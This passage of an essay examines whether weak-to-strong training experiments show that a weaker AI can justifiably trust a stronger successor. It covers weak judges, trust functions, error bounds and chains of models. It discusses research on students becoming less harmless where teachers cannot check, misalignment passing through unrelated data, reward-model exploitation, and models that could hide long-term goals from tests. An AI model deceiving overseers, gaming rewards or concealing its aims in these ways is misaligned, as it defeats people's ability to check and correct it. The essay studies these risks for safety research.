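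Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model they were predicting. For the models whose explanations helped most, this removed about a third of the errors. An explanation by a different model that had given the same answer helped almost as much, so most of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. Randomness in the models' answers was not the main reason for the remaining errors. For Gemma 3 27B, explanations removed 35% of the errors, but a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have removed 91%.

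The failures are more relevant to trust than the averages. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of errors, compared with 43% for a dataset on diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, and explained that when the numbers were equal, its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A predecessor might hope to rely on a successor's principles without foreseeing each choice, but GPT-5.2 didn't follow its stated principle even in the next choice. For the models whose figures the paper lists individually, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

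Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied models' tendencies rather than single answers. For example, they measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in each school subject when a user objects. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a model's record in some situations and had it predict that model's rates in others. Of the 12 model configurations, six were small or mid-sized and six were versions of newer frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

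The correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation. Models that predicted their own behaviour from the same record did worse, at 0.19. The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models in the study, at 0.53. This average worked very well for a test of whether models exploit flaws in how a task is scored (0.89), but not at all for one of the tests of whether AI agents break the policies they are given (−0.09), on which models differed a great deal. A predecessor might therefore predict a successor fairly well as long as the successor behaves like other models. It would have little basis for prediction where the successor behaves differently, and if the successor is more capable than any earlier system, there are no equally capable models to average.

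Results on a simpler task, predicting only whether another model will succeed, are mixed. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites 2022 work in which smaller language models could predict the performance of larger ones on certain tasks. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictions, tested small language models fine-tuned for the purpose and found them uncompetitive with its other predictors.

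Unpredictability between a weaker and a stronger model is easy to find in these measurements, especially over long tasks and in moral choices. The original weak-to-strong experiments used tasks with less of it.

### Who trusts whom

Longer tasks alone would not make the experiment a case of Vingean reflection, because the teacher makes no decision about the student. Its only role in training is to give a probability for each training example. It also answers the test questions, but only so that the experimenters can calculate its agreement with the student. It never receives the student's answers and cannot reject a student that does badly.

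In the experiment, it is the student that relies on the teacher. The student has to learn a task from the teacher's labels, which may be wrong, and the confidence loss sets how much weight those labels get. Setting that weight is like deciding how far to defer to a less capable adviser, except that the experimenters made the decision for the student.

Before Deep Blue played, its programmers decided to run it, and they could have decided not to. The teacher makes no similar decision. Its labelling also happens before the student is tested and helps determine what the student becomes, but it labels each example just as it would if no student existed. Each label is a judgment about a science question or a chess position, not about the student that will learn from it. Arbital describes Vingean reflection as partly the study of how an agent wants thinking to be done, which may differ from how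 it currently thinks. The labels reflect only the teacher's current thinking, including mistakes that an agent would not want its successor to repeat.

Experimenters could easily add a decision to the procedure. Before the test, the teacher would choose whether to answer each question itself or hand it to the student, and the experimenters would then score its choices. In the plain-training example above, a teacher that kept every question would score 60%, and one that handed them all over would score 72%. But a teacher that has only its own labels has no good reason to prefer either option, because the original procedure gives it no evidence about the student.

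### The case for the comparison

Someone who thinks the experiments do bear on Vingean reflection could reply that approval is just a detail of the setup. On this view, the teacher's signal has to determine how the student behaves in cases that the teacher cannot solve, and the teacher cannot foresee that behavior. Generalization connects the signal to the behavior. It is an abstract property of the student, much like Deep Blue's playing to win, and one can rely on such a property without foreseeing any particular output. If so, each successful experiment is an example of well-placed reliance on a smarter system. This argument is good, and partly right.

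The teacher's signal affects what the student does in cases the teacher cannot solve, but other factors matter too. Burns and colleagues found that students trained on equally accurate labels generalized very differently depending on where the errors fell. The outcome also depended on what the students had learned in pretraining and on the experimenters' choice of training method. A predecessor that relied on its signal to determine its successor's behaviour would need information about all of these factors, and the teacher has none.

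That the teacher cannot foresee the student's corrections is true, within the narrow limits of a yes-or-no answer or a single move.

The argument is weakest where it compares generalization to playing to win. Deep Blue selects its moves by playing towards the best-valued position, even from positions it has never met, whereas a student's good generalization means only that its answers on a test were mostly right. That gives some reason to expect good answers on similar questions, but it doesn't show how the student arrives at them. Burns and colleagues suggest some properties that would support the argument better: the student should disagree with wrong labels, the desired behaviour should come naturally to it, and its answers should be consistent with one another. Researchers could check consistency without knowing the right answers, but a student that perfectly imitated a consistent teacher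 would also pass. The paper leaves the search for further properties to future work.

An agent can rely on an abstract property of its successor without foreseeing the successor's outputs, and the theory of Vingean reflection depends on this. But whoever relies on the property needs a reason to do so before the successor acts, and in these experiments only the researchers can have one. They could use the results for one group of students as a reason to expect the next student to do well, much as a chess program's owner might use its record as a reason to enter it in a tournament. Burns and colleagues use "trust" to mean people's trust in the training methods, and they expect that strong benchmark results will not be enough to justify it. They also want to understand when and why the methods work. That understanding would bring a researcher much closer to the position of Deep Blue's programmers,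 but the small model would still only have supplied the labels.

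## Whether the weaker model can judge the stronger one

The second condition is that the predecessor itself must judge the successor. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the experimenters judge the strong model, because calculating PGR requires the ground truth. Burns and colleagues held out a model and datasets while developing their methods, which guards against methods that suit only the data used to develop them, but the experimenters still judge the result.

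Burns and colleagues' results on early stopping give some idea of how much access to ground-truth labels helped. A teacher without those labels could stop training when the student best fits the teacher's own labels. On the language tasks, this raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by only about 5 points, a third of the gain from stopping when the student scored highest against the ground truth. They list how to reliably estimate a student's errors without labels as an open question.

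### Scoring the teacher's labels

A teacher might at least be able to tell which of its own labels are right. Arda Uzunoğlu, Alvin Zhang and Daniel Khashabi test this in *Trust Functions*. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers take the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer and feed them to a small network, the trust function, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

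Training this network requires a source set of questions with known answers. The teacher answers them, the researchers mark each answer right or wrong, and the network learns to predict the marks from the activations. The researchers then apply the network to the teacher's labels on a target set of questions, without using the correct answers to those questions. They rank the labels by the network's score, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train the student only on those.

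For world knowledge, the source set was MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and the targets were five other such collections. For mathematics, the trust function usually learned from one set of problems and scored the teacher's answers to a harder set. For chess, the source and target puzzles came from the same website.

A standard measure of such scores is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With small teachers from the Qwen3 family, the AUC was 0.92 for world knowledge, 0.91 for chess and 0.83 for mathematics. Of the labels the researchers kept, about 98% were right in world knowledge, 95% in chess and 69% in mathematics.

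The AUCs behind the world-knowledge average varied widely. They were between 0.99 and 1 on three of the five collections, but 0.85 on a set of science questions and 0.76 on questions about social situations. Trust functions trained and tested on the same collection averaged only 0.82. The researchers attribute the better result from training on MMLU to its size, about 100,000 training examples. Overlap between MMLU and the three highest-scoring collections would produce the same pattern, so it is worth ruling out.

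In chess, the trust function's AUC was 0.96 when it read the activations at the end of the teacher's answer, but only 0.74 at the end of the question. Much of the evidence therefore appears only after the teacher has answered, whereas a predecessor has to decide whether to trust its successor before the successor acts.

The other test changed the format of the task. A trust function trained on chess moves and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Its scores were still fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about 3 percentage points. A trust function can therefore estimate roughly how many labels are correct even when it barely separates the correct labels from the incorrect ones.

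### Training on the trusted labels

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of some of the larger students. "All labels" means teacher's labels selected without regard to trust, and "ground truth" means correct labels for the same number of examples.

| Task and models | Teacher | Student before training | All labels | Trusted labels | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge, Qwen3 | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
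| Mathematics, Qwen3 | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Mathematics, Gemma to Llama | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess, Qwen3 | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2 | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtering made the most obvious difference with the Gemma teacher, whose unfiltered labels made the Llama student worse. It helped much less with the Qwen3 models in mathematics. Across the paper's 20 main pairings of teacher and student, training on trusted labels worked significantly better than training on ground truth in five, significantly worse in seven, and not significantly differently in the other eight.

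Imperfect labels can beat correct ones, but the two groups of students in this comparison also trained on different puzzles. The ground-truth students trained on a random selection, while the others trained on 50,000 puzzles selected by the trust function. When the researchers kept those 50,000 but corrected the 5% of labels that differed from the answer key, the largest Qwen3 student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. Most of its advantage over ordinary ground-truth training therefore came from the choice of puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but choosing other puzzles of matching difficulty helped only the smaller students. Some of the supposedly wrong moves were also good, since a chess engine often rated them above the official answer.

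Because the paper measures recovery from the student's score before training, its figures can be lower or higher than PGR. For the Qwen3 models in mathematics, recovery is 91% and PGR is 97%. For OLMo2 in chess, recovery is 76% and PGR is 50%. The student's starting score in chess was zero because untrained models often failed to write a valid move, so recovery counts learning the answer format as progress in chess.

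These results also depended partly on the researchers' answer key. In world knowledge, the researchers set the number of training examples by counting how many of the teacher's labels were correct, up to 2,000. They did not use the key to choose the labels, and they point out that in practice one could use a small labelled sample to set the number.

The results for the teacher's reported confidence bear more directly on the second condition. When the researchers asked the Qwen3 chess teacher how confident it was and kept the labels it rated highest, the largest student scored 33.4%, down from 38.1% without filtering. The teacher's activations contained useful evidence about its mistakes, but only a separate network, which people had trained using correct answers, could extract it. A predecessor could use such a network as a tool, but in these experiments only the researchers used it, to examine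 the teacher.

### A limit on the share of wrong labels

Ranking labels by trust doesn't settle how many to keep. If a small labelled sample from the target task is available, *Trust Functions* offers a rule for this. Choose a threshold, and look at the n labels in the sample whose scores are at or above it. If a share r of them is wrong, an upper limit on the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is

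U = r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where log is the natural logarithm and δ is the accepted risk that the true share exceeds the limit. Suppose 600 labels pass the threshold and 30 are wrong, so r is 0.05. With δ also at 0.05, the added margin is √(3.0/1200), or 0.05, and U is about 0.10. We can then say with 95% confidence that no more than about one in ten of the labels above the threshold is wrong. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

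The researchers tried this with 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, a maximum error rate of 10% and a δ of 0.1. They chose 0.895, the lowest threshold for which U was no more than 10%. This threshold kept 16% of a separate pool of labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

The guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, but the paper chose its threshold after checking up to 3,000 candidates on the same sample. With so many candidates, some threshold is likely to look better than it is. Correcting for this by dividing δ by 3,000 raised the lowest achievable U to about 0.15, so no threshold passed. The paper discloses this and suggests considering fewer thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one half of the sample and testing it on the other. The chess result is encouraging evidence that the rule works in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover it.

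Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the limit assumes that the sampled cases are independent and that future cases come from the same population, and it can't detect whether that population has changed. If an engine plays to win in practice and to lose in tournaments, a hundred thousand practice games would give a very small margin of error, but the limit would still be wrong about tournaments. The limit also covers only the average, so a 5% error rate overall could include being wrong about every program of one kind.

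### Marking a better model against one's own answers

All of this concerns the weaker model's labels, but a predecessor has to judge its successor's answers and eventually its actions. Fitting a trust function to the successor's activations is possible in principle, and the researchers do fit new ones when students become teachers in a chain. But this would require correct answers to tasks similar to those that matter, because the scores transferred badly from chess to multiple-choice questions. Even a perfect trust function would estimate only whether an answer is right. Total trust is a much broader criterion that covers every quantity on which a decision might depend.

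A weaker model without an answer key could use its own answers to grade a stronger model. The made-up teacher, which was 60% accurate, agreed with its plainly trained student on 76% of questions and with the student trained with the confidence loss on 73%. It would therefore rank the plainly trained student higher, although that student was less accurate (72% against 81%). A perfect student would agree with the teacher on only 60% of questions and so would rank last.

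In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this distortion in real models. They took 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and used some of the models in turn as the judge, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understate that of stronger ones. A judge marks a right answer wrong if it got the question wrong itself, and marks a wrong answer right if it chose the same one.

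When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against ground truth.

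A judge can also decide whether an answer is right without first writing its own. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 models on difficult questions from 14 fields. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge accepted more answers from the less accurate model.

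More generally, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly justified, because the models most similar to a capable judge were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A predecessor that judged candidate successors this way would tend to favour the ones that shared its mistakes. Students that are more similar to their teacher also tend to gain less from weak-to-strong training, so the predecessor would be favouring candidates that had less to gain from its labels.

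This study included judges both weaker and stronger than the models they judged, and it does not show that similarity causes the higher scores. But a weak-to-strong student is especially hard for its teacher to judge, because the student learned from labels that contain the teacher's mistakes.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured how closely cheaper, weaker models matched the ratings that GPT-5.2, a stronger model, gave to answers. GPT-5-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5.2's across all answers, but only 0.54 among answers to the same question. Choosing the best answer by GPT-5-mini's ratings recovered only 52% of the possible gain, and using the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano recovered 2%. A weaker judge can therefore seem reliable overall but be a poor guide to which of several answers to accept. However, GPT-5.2's ratings may themselves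 be wrong.

### More judges, with the same mistakes

If one weak judge is unreliable, a predecessor might consult several. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models decide which of two replies was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. A common approximation turns the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

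effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two kinds of prompt. The correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was much higher, 0.56, among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although they come from three different companies. Each was right on 91 to 93% of a standard set of comparisons, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

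*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Building judges differently may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and systems designed specifically for making decisions were wrong in many of the same cases.

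Hossain and colleagues found some evidence that weaker judges can be useful alongside stronger ones. The errors of a frontier model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07, so a small model's vote added information that a second frontier model's vote often did not. On a set of safety comparisons, three frontier judges reached 68% accuracy by majority vote, while a panel of six frontier and five small models reached 71.3%. On the standard comparisons, however, the three frontier models did better, with 93.3% against the larger panel's 91.5%.

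Goel and colleagues likewise found that a weak teacher is sometimes right where a stronger model is wrong. On some test questions, the teacher was right but the stronger model was wrong even after training on ground truth. Students trained on the teacher's labels answered 42% of these questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that a weaker judge can catch some of a stronger model's mistakes. People still need cases with known answers to learn when to rely on the weaker judge, and Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for this purpose.

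### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Patterns of agreement limit how accurate models can be. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning into a method for finding every set of accuracies logically consistent with the judges' answers. The method doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent.

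The made-up teacher shows how wide the remaining range can be. Suppose it is somehow given its own accuracy, 60%, and the share of questions on which it disagrees with the student trained with the confidence loss, 27%. The student's accuracy could then be anywhere from 33%, if the student is wrong in every disagreement, to 87%, if it is right in every one. The true figure is 81%.

Assuming that the student's and teacher's errors are independent would usually narrow the range to a single number, but here that number is impossible. A student whose errors were unrelated to the teacher's could agree with it on at most 60% of questions. This student agrees on 73%, because training on the teacher's labels has made their errors dependent.

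A different approach models the judge's own mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates, meaning how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, into the estimate of another model's performance. In the simplest version, if p is the model's real accuracy, then

share of answers accepted = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

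Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 78% of a successor's answers, the successor's accuracy is 80%. But a more capable successor may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If the judge accepts 50% of the successor's wrong answers, the same 78% acceptance rate implies only 70% accuracy. The judge's record with weaker models would not reveal the change. The paper offers a version of this calculation for judges whose reliability varies between kinds of question, which helps if someone knows or can bound the rates for each kind.

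Researchers can also check whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that inconsistency rose by about 200% when the answers were closer in quality. This is a problem for a predecessor that has to choose between two good candidates. People were also frequently inconsistent on complex tasks. Checking consistency can expose an unreliable judge, but it can miss one that is consistently wrong.

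A predecessor could still judge its successor on a random sample of tasks whose results it can check, such as programs with reliable tests. It could then calculate an upper limit on the successor's error rate in the same way as for the teacher's labels. This would give the predecessor its own evidence about the successor, which the teacher doesn't get in any weak-to-strong experiment described so far. The limit would hold only for tasks of the kind in the sample. But a predecessor also wants a smarter successor for tasks whose results it cannot check, and to rely on the successor for those, it would need some other reason to expect the same error rate.

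## Whether aims carry over as well as accuracy

Deep Blue's programmers could correct its habit of exchanging pawns too early without changing the result it played for. Chess programs can therefore differ in the quality of their moves, in their habits and in their aims. A weak-to-strong student may learn from its teacher correct answers, a disposition such as fairness, or an aim that it pursues even when nobody checks. Trust in a successor, the third condition, depends on its aims, but PGR measures only the accuracy of its answers. Some researchers have measured dispositions instead, and a few experiments come closer to measuring aims.

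### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether students can become more trustworthy than their teachers as well as more accurate. An earlier version of the paper, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), gives the details. They tested four properties:

- Fairness. The model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The measure is the gap between the shares of men and women for whom it predicts a high income.
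- Robustness to unfamiliar text. The model judges the sentiment of sentences rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English.
- Robustness to attack. The model classifies text that someone has altered slightly to make it fail.
- Privacy. The model trains on emails from the Enron Corporation. The researchers then give it the beginning of an email and measure how much of the real continuation it reproduces.

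The teacher had 14 million parameters and the student 410 million. In one variant, neither model was trained for the property. In another, only the teacher was, which for fairness meant adding a penalty that grew as its predictions became more closely related to sex. In the last variant, the student also received such training while learning from the teacher's labels. The table shows where the student outperformed its teacher on a property and a strong model trained on ground truth outperformed both.

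| Trained for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar text | Attack | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Teacher and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When only the teacher had the extra training, its students surpassed it only on unfamiliar text, with 75% accuracy against 72%. But trust doesn't require a successor to surpass its predecessor, which may be satisfied if the successor keeps a good property. Fairness carried over in this weaker sense, since students of the fairer teacher were fairer than students of the ordinary one. Training the teacher against attacks raised its accuracy on altered text from 71% to 78%, and its students improved too, though they did not surpass it.

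Privacy hardly carried over. The extra training lowered the teacher's share of reproduced text from 18% to 14%, but its student's share fell only from 45% to 44%. The student had trained on different emails, and larger models tend to memorize more of their training data. A teacher's outputs don't show a student how much of its own data to forget. Training the student directly for privacy lowered its share to 26%, still well above the teacher's.

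Anyone who has a model's predictions and knows each person's sex can calculate this fairness gap without knowing what anyone actually earned. A predecessor could therefore check its successor for this disposition without knowing the correct answers, which it would usually need to check accuracy.

Training both models for the property gave the most consistent results, and it lowered accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points for fairness and robustness to attack. However, robustness to attack no longer improved from teacher to student when the teacher had 70 million parameters. Because the researchers also trained the student for the property directly, these results are weaker evidence of what the teacher's labels can pass on. The method is useful for any property that a formula can express, but most of the aims people would want a successor to have cannot be expressed that way.

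### Good behaviour where the teacher can see it

Developers' goals for an assistant can conflict. For example, a more helpful assistant may answer requests that a more harmless one would refuse. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied how such a conflict affects a student's harmlessness. Some students learned only harmlessness from a weak teacher. Others learned it from the same teacher while also training towards a conflicting goal, and the researchers recorded the cases in which these students became less harmless.

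A loss is most worrying in cases that the student understands and the teacher does not, because the teacher is unlikely to notice it. Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on ground truth, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their "deception score" is the share of newly wrong answers that fall in cases the student knows but the teacher does not. If the conflicting goal turned 100 right answers wrong, and 40 of them were in such cases, the score would be 0.4.

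In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the capability gap between teacher and student widened. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained students directly on the teacher's preferences between replies, including with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

These measurements do not establish deception. The score measures where the student's mistakes fall, and they could fall there even if the student had no representation of its teacher's knowledge. Where the teacher's confidence is low, its labels push the student only weakly towards the harmless answer, so a conflicting goal can more easily prevail. A more capable student also has more cases within its knowledge but outside its teacher's, and some mistakes will fall among them by chance. Yang and colleagues found, for one teacher, that the score grew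 faster than the proportion of such cases, so chance does not explain the whole increase.

They also compared students that had no conflicting goal with models trained on ground truth and found the same pattern, but acknowledge that the teacher's wrong labels might be the cause. In the experiments with a conflicting goal, keeping only the teacher's correct and confident labels did not reduce the score. That makes wrong labels a less likely explanation in those experiments, but we would still expect this result if the student had too little guidance on cases its teacher does not understand. Using a model sized between the teacher and student helped somewhat.

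Whatever their cause, these mistakes would be hard for a predecessor to find. Most of them wouldn't appear in a sample of tasks it could check, so an upper limit on errors calculated from that sample could be far too low for other tasks.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on a trait that nobody meant it to teach. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could give another a trait through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) have since replicated the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. In one experiment, they instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding improperly formatted output, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on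 10,000 of the remaining lists. For most animals, the copy then named that animal as its favourite more often than a control copy trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

The effect can be large. When the instruction concerned Donald Trump, a student built on the Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish one teacher's numbers from the control numbers (AUC 0.53). Chess moves also transmitted the preferences, though usually less strongly. Some students became less likely to name the intended animal, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect. The original experiments also used computer code and written reasoning as training data, and tested whether a tendency towards misaligned behaviour carried over.

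A trait can even pass through text that contradicts it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on a teacher's paraphrases raised students' preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18 points when the text contradicted it. Inspecting training data for unwanted content is therefore not enough, though people could still test the model that produced the data.

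Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction. Training a student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student barely picked up the trait. Different models represent concepts with different directions, which would explain why the effect depends on teacher and student having the same base model.

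The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when training adjusted all of a model's parameters. It occurred only with LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small addition to them. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none, compared with 9% for the original model. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA.

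The teacher and student in a weak-to-strong experiment usually differ in size and so start from different parameters, which means subliminal learning probably contributes little to the results. It is more relevant to an agent that trains a modified copy of itself. Even by reading every line of the training data, the agent could not be sure of keeping its faults out of the copy, and it could not count on passing on its good traits either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training can strengthen a related trait more than the teacher's own. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment, while aligned teachers could reverse misalignment in a student.

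It is also unclear whether anything like an aim passes to the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies of preferences used teachers that favoured something, such as owls. Those studies cannot show whether the student acquired the preference or only the concept of owls, because a teacher that hated owls might also produce a student that mentions them often.

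Even if a trait always passed from teacher to student through subliminal learning, that would not be enough for it to tile, because the teacher makes no choice about the student. The trait could persist for generations without any predecessor having approved it.

### Answering as the teacher would

Training models to be honest raises a related problem, because rules other than "say what is true" also fit a teacher's labels. A model trained on human labels might become what researchers call a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer. Burns and colleagues discuss this worry, which comes from theoretical work by Paul Christiano and others on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check.

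Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe and gets 50 wrong. A student that always told the truth would disagree with 50 labels, while a perfect simulator of the reviewer would disagree with none, so training on the labels favours the simulator. If someone removed the 50 mistakes, both students would fit the other 950 labels perfectly, and training would still not favour the truthful one. They would disagree only on programs the reviewer misjudges, where the reviewer would think the truthful student was wrong.

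A human simulator would be dangerous to rely on even if it didn't aim to mislead people, because its answers would be no better than the reviewer's on the programs the reviewer needs help with. Checking more programs that the reviewer understands would not reveal the problem.

Weak-to-strong experiments provide encouraging evidence against the worry that a student will simply simulate its teacher, since a student that did so could not score well above the teacher. Imitation saliency, or how easily the student can simulate its teacher, makes this evidence weaker for human teachers, because a model trained on human writing may be able to simulate people much more easily than it can simulate a weak teacher model.

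### Training an assistant against the reward model

A reward model influences aims more directly, because an assistant is trained to score highly on it. Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant this way, and they left open whether a reward model trained by a weak teacher would stay reliable when an assistant is optimized against it.

The reward models recovered little of the performance gap. Demski thinks this limits the use of weak-to-strong training in any larger alignment plan that involves reward modelling. One of the paper's authors told him that they had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails.

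High accuracy would not settle the matter. Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of replies, whereas optimization selects the highest-scoring replies, including any that the reward model overrates. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's replies contain a flaw that leads the reward model to score them above all others. If the assistant writes several replies independently and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a flawed reply whenever it has written one.

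| Replies written | Chance that the assistant keeps a flawed one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Only the amount of searching changes between rows; the reward model and its accuracy on the assistant's replies stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself instead of selecting among finished replies, but it also favours whatever scores highly. If the reward model learned its mistake from a weak teacher, that teacher would probably approve the flawed replies too.

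Jeon and colleagues trained students on a weak teacher's preferences, and GPT-4o rated the students' replies higher than their teachers'. This is some evidence that a weak teacher's preferences can guide an assistant. To test how robust those preferences are, researchers could increase optimization step by step and see whether the replies keep improving by a trusted standard or only by the reward model's scores. Burns and colleagues' alignment plan assumes either that a small amount of optimization will be enough or that developers can make the reward model robust to more optimization.

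### Asking for honest answers

Someone more hopeful about weak-to-strong training could reply that aims need no separate treatment. If a weak teacher could reliably get honest answers from a much stronger model, people could ask that model whether a program is safe to run, whether a plan would harm anyone, or what it would do if nobody were watching. *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision* (2025) reports some progress with honesty. Its method trains a small honest model on very little data, then uses that model's labels, some of them flawed, to make larger models more honest.

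Burns and colleagues have a similar use in mind. They define honesty as a model reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Ideally, the judgments elicited by weak-to-strong training would be robust enough to serve as a reward model. If not, people could still ask the model individual questions, as an oracle, and use the answers to look for a better solution. Demski also thinks weak-to-strong generalization is relevant to aims, since we lack accurate labels for human values. He adds that generalization that was always correct in practice would solve alignment, but he does not conclude that this is the best way to think about alignment.

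Reliable honesty would help a great deal, because a predecessor could use honest answers as evidence about its successor's aims, which a test score does not provide. But it is hard to show that the answers are honest on the questions that matter. Researchers can test honesty about science because they can find out what a model knows and compare it with what the model reports. They have no comparable way to check what a model says it would do if nobody were watching. A human simulator would give the reassuring answer that people hoped for, and a model with good aims might give the same answer.

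A model can also be honest but wrong about itself. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models on average predicted their own behaviour less well than Claude Sonnet 4 predicted it. An honest successor might therefore describe aims that do not guide its behaviour.

Part of this difficulty goes away if the model that answers the questions is not the successor. Burns and colleagues assume that a pretrained model can be highly capable without having long-term goals. Developers could elicit honest judgments from such a model and use them to examine another system that does have goals. They would have to trust the first model's answers but not let it act, which is a smaller risk. They could also check whether the first model answers related questions consistently. This is the best version of the reply, and the method would be an advance even if it caught only some dangerous successors.

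Whether aims carry over depends on assumptions that Burns and colleagues say need checking and that weak-to-strong scores do not test. Honesty has to be a natural enough concept for the model that a weak teacher can pick it out, and the model has to extend the concept to new cases in a way that people would endorse if they understood those cases. The pretrained model must also have no long-term goals of its own. A high PGR would not rule out such goals, because a model that hid them could answer the test questions just as well.

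## What happens when the training is repeated in a chain

The fourth condition is that trust must be repeatable. Several research groups have built chains of models in which each student teaches the next, larger one. They scored the models along the way, so we can see whether performance holds up over several links, but not whether any model had grounds to trust its successor.

### Many small steps or one large one

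On chess puzzles, weak-to-strong training worked well when teacher and student were close in size and badly when they were far apart. Burns and colleagues therefore tried to cross a large gap in small steps, which they call bootstrapping. Alignment researchers have long had the idea that people could align a slightly superhuman model, use it to align a smarter one, and so on. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the first teacher and the last student. Over three rounds of training, each model labelled puzzles for the next larger one.

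Bootstrapping raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy levelled off for larger students when training took one large step, but kept rising when it took small steps. In preliminary experiments, the gains on language tasks were small, and reward modelling did not improve. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense, because chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student widened. On the other tasks it stayed about the same or rose, so there was less to gain from small steps.

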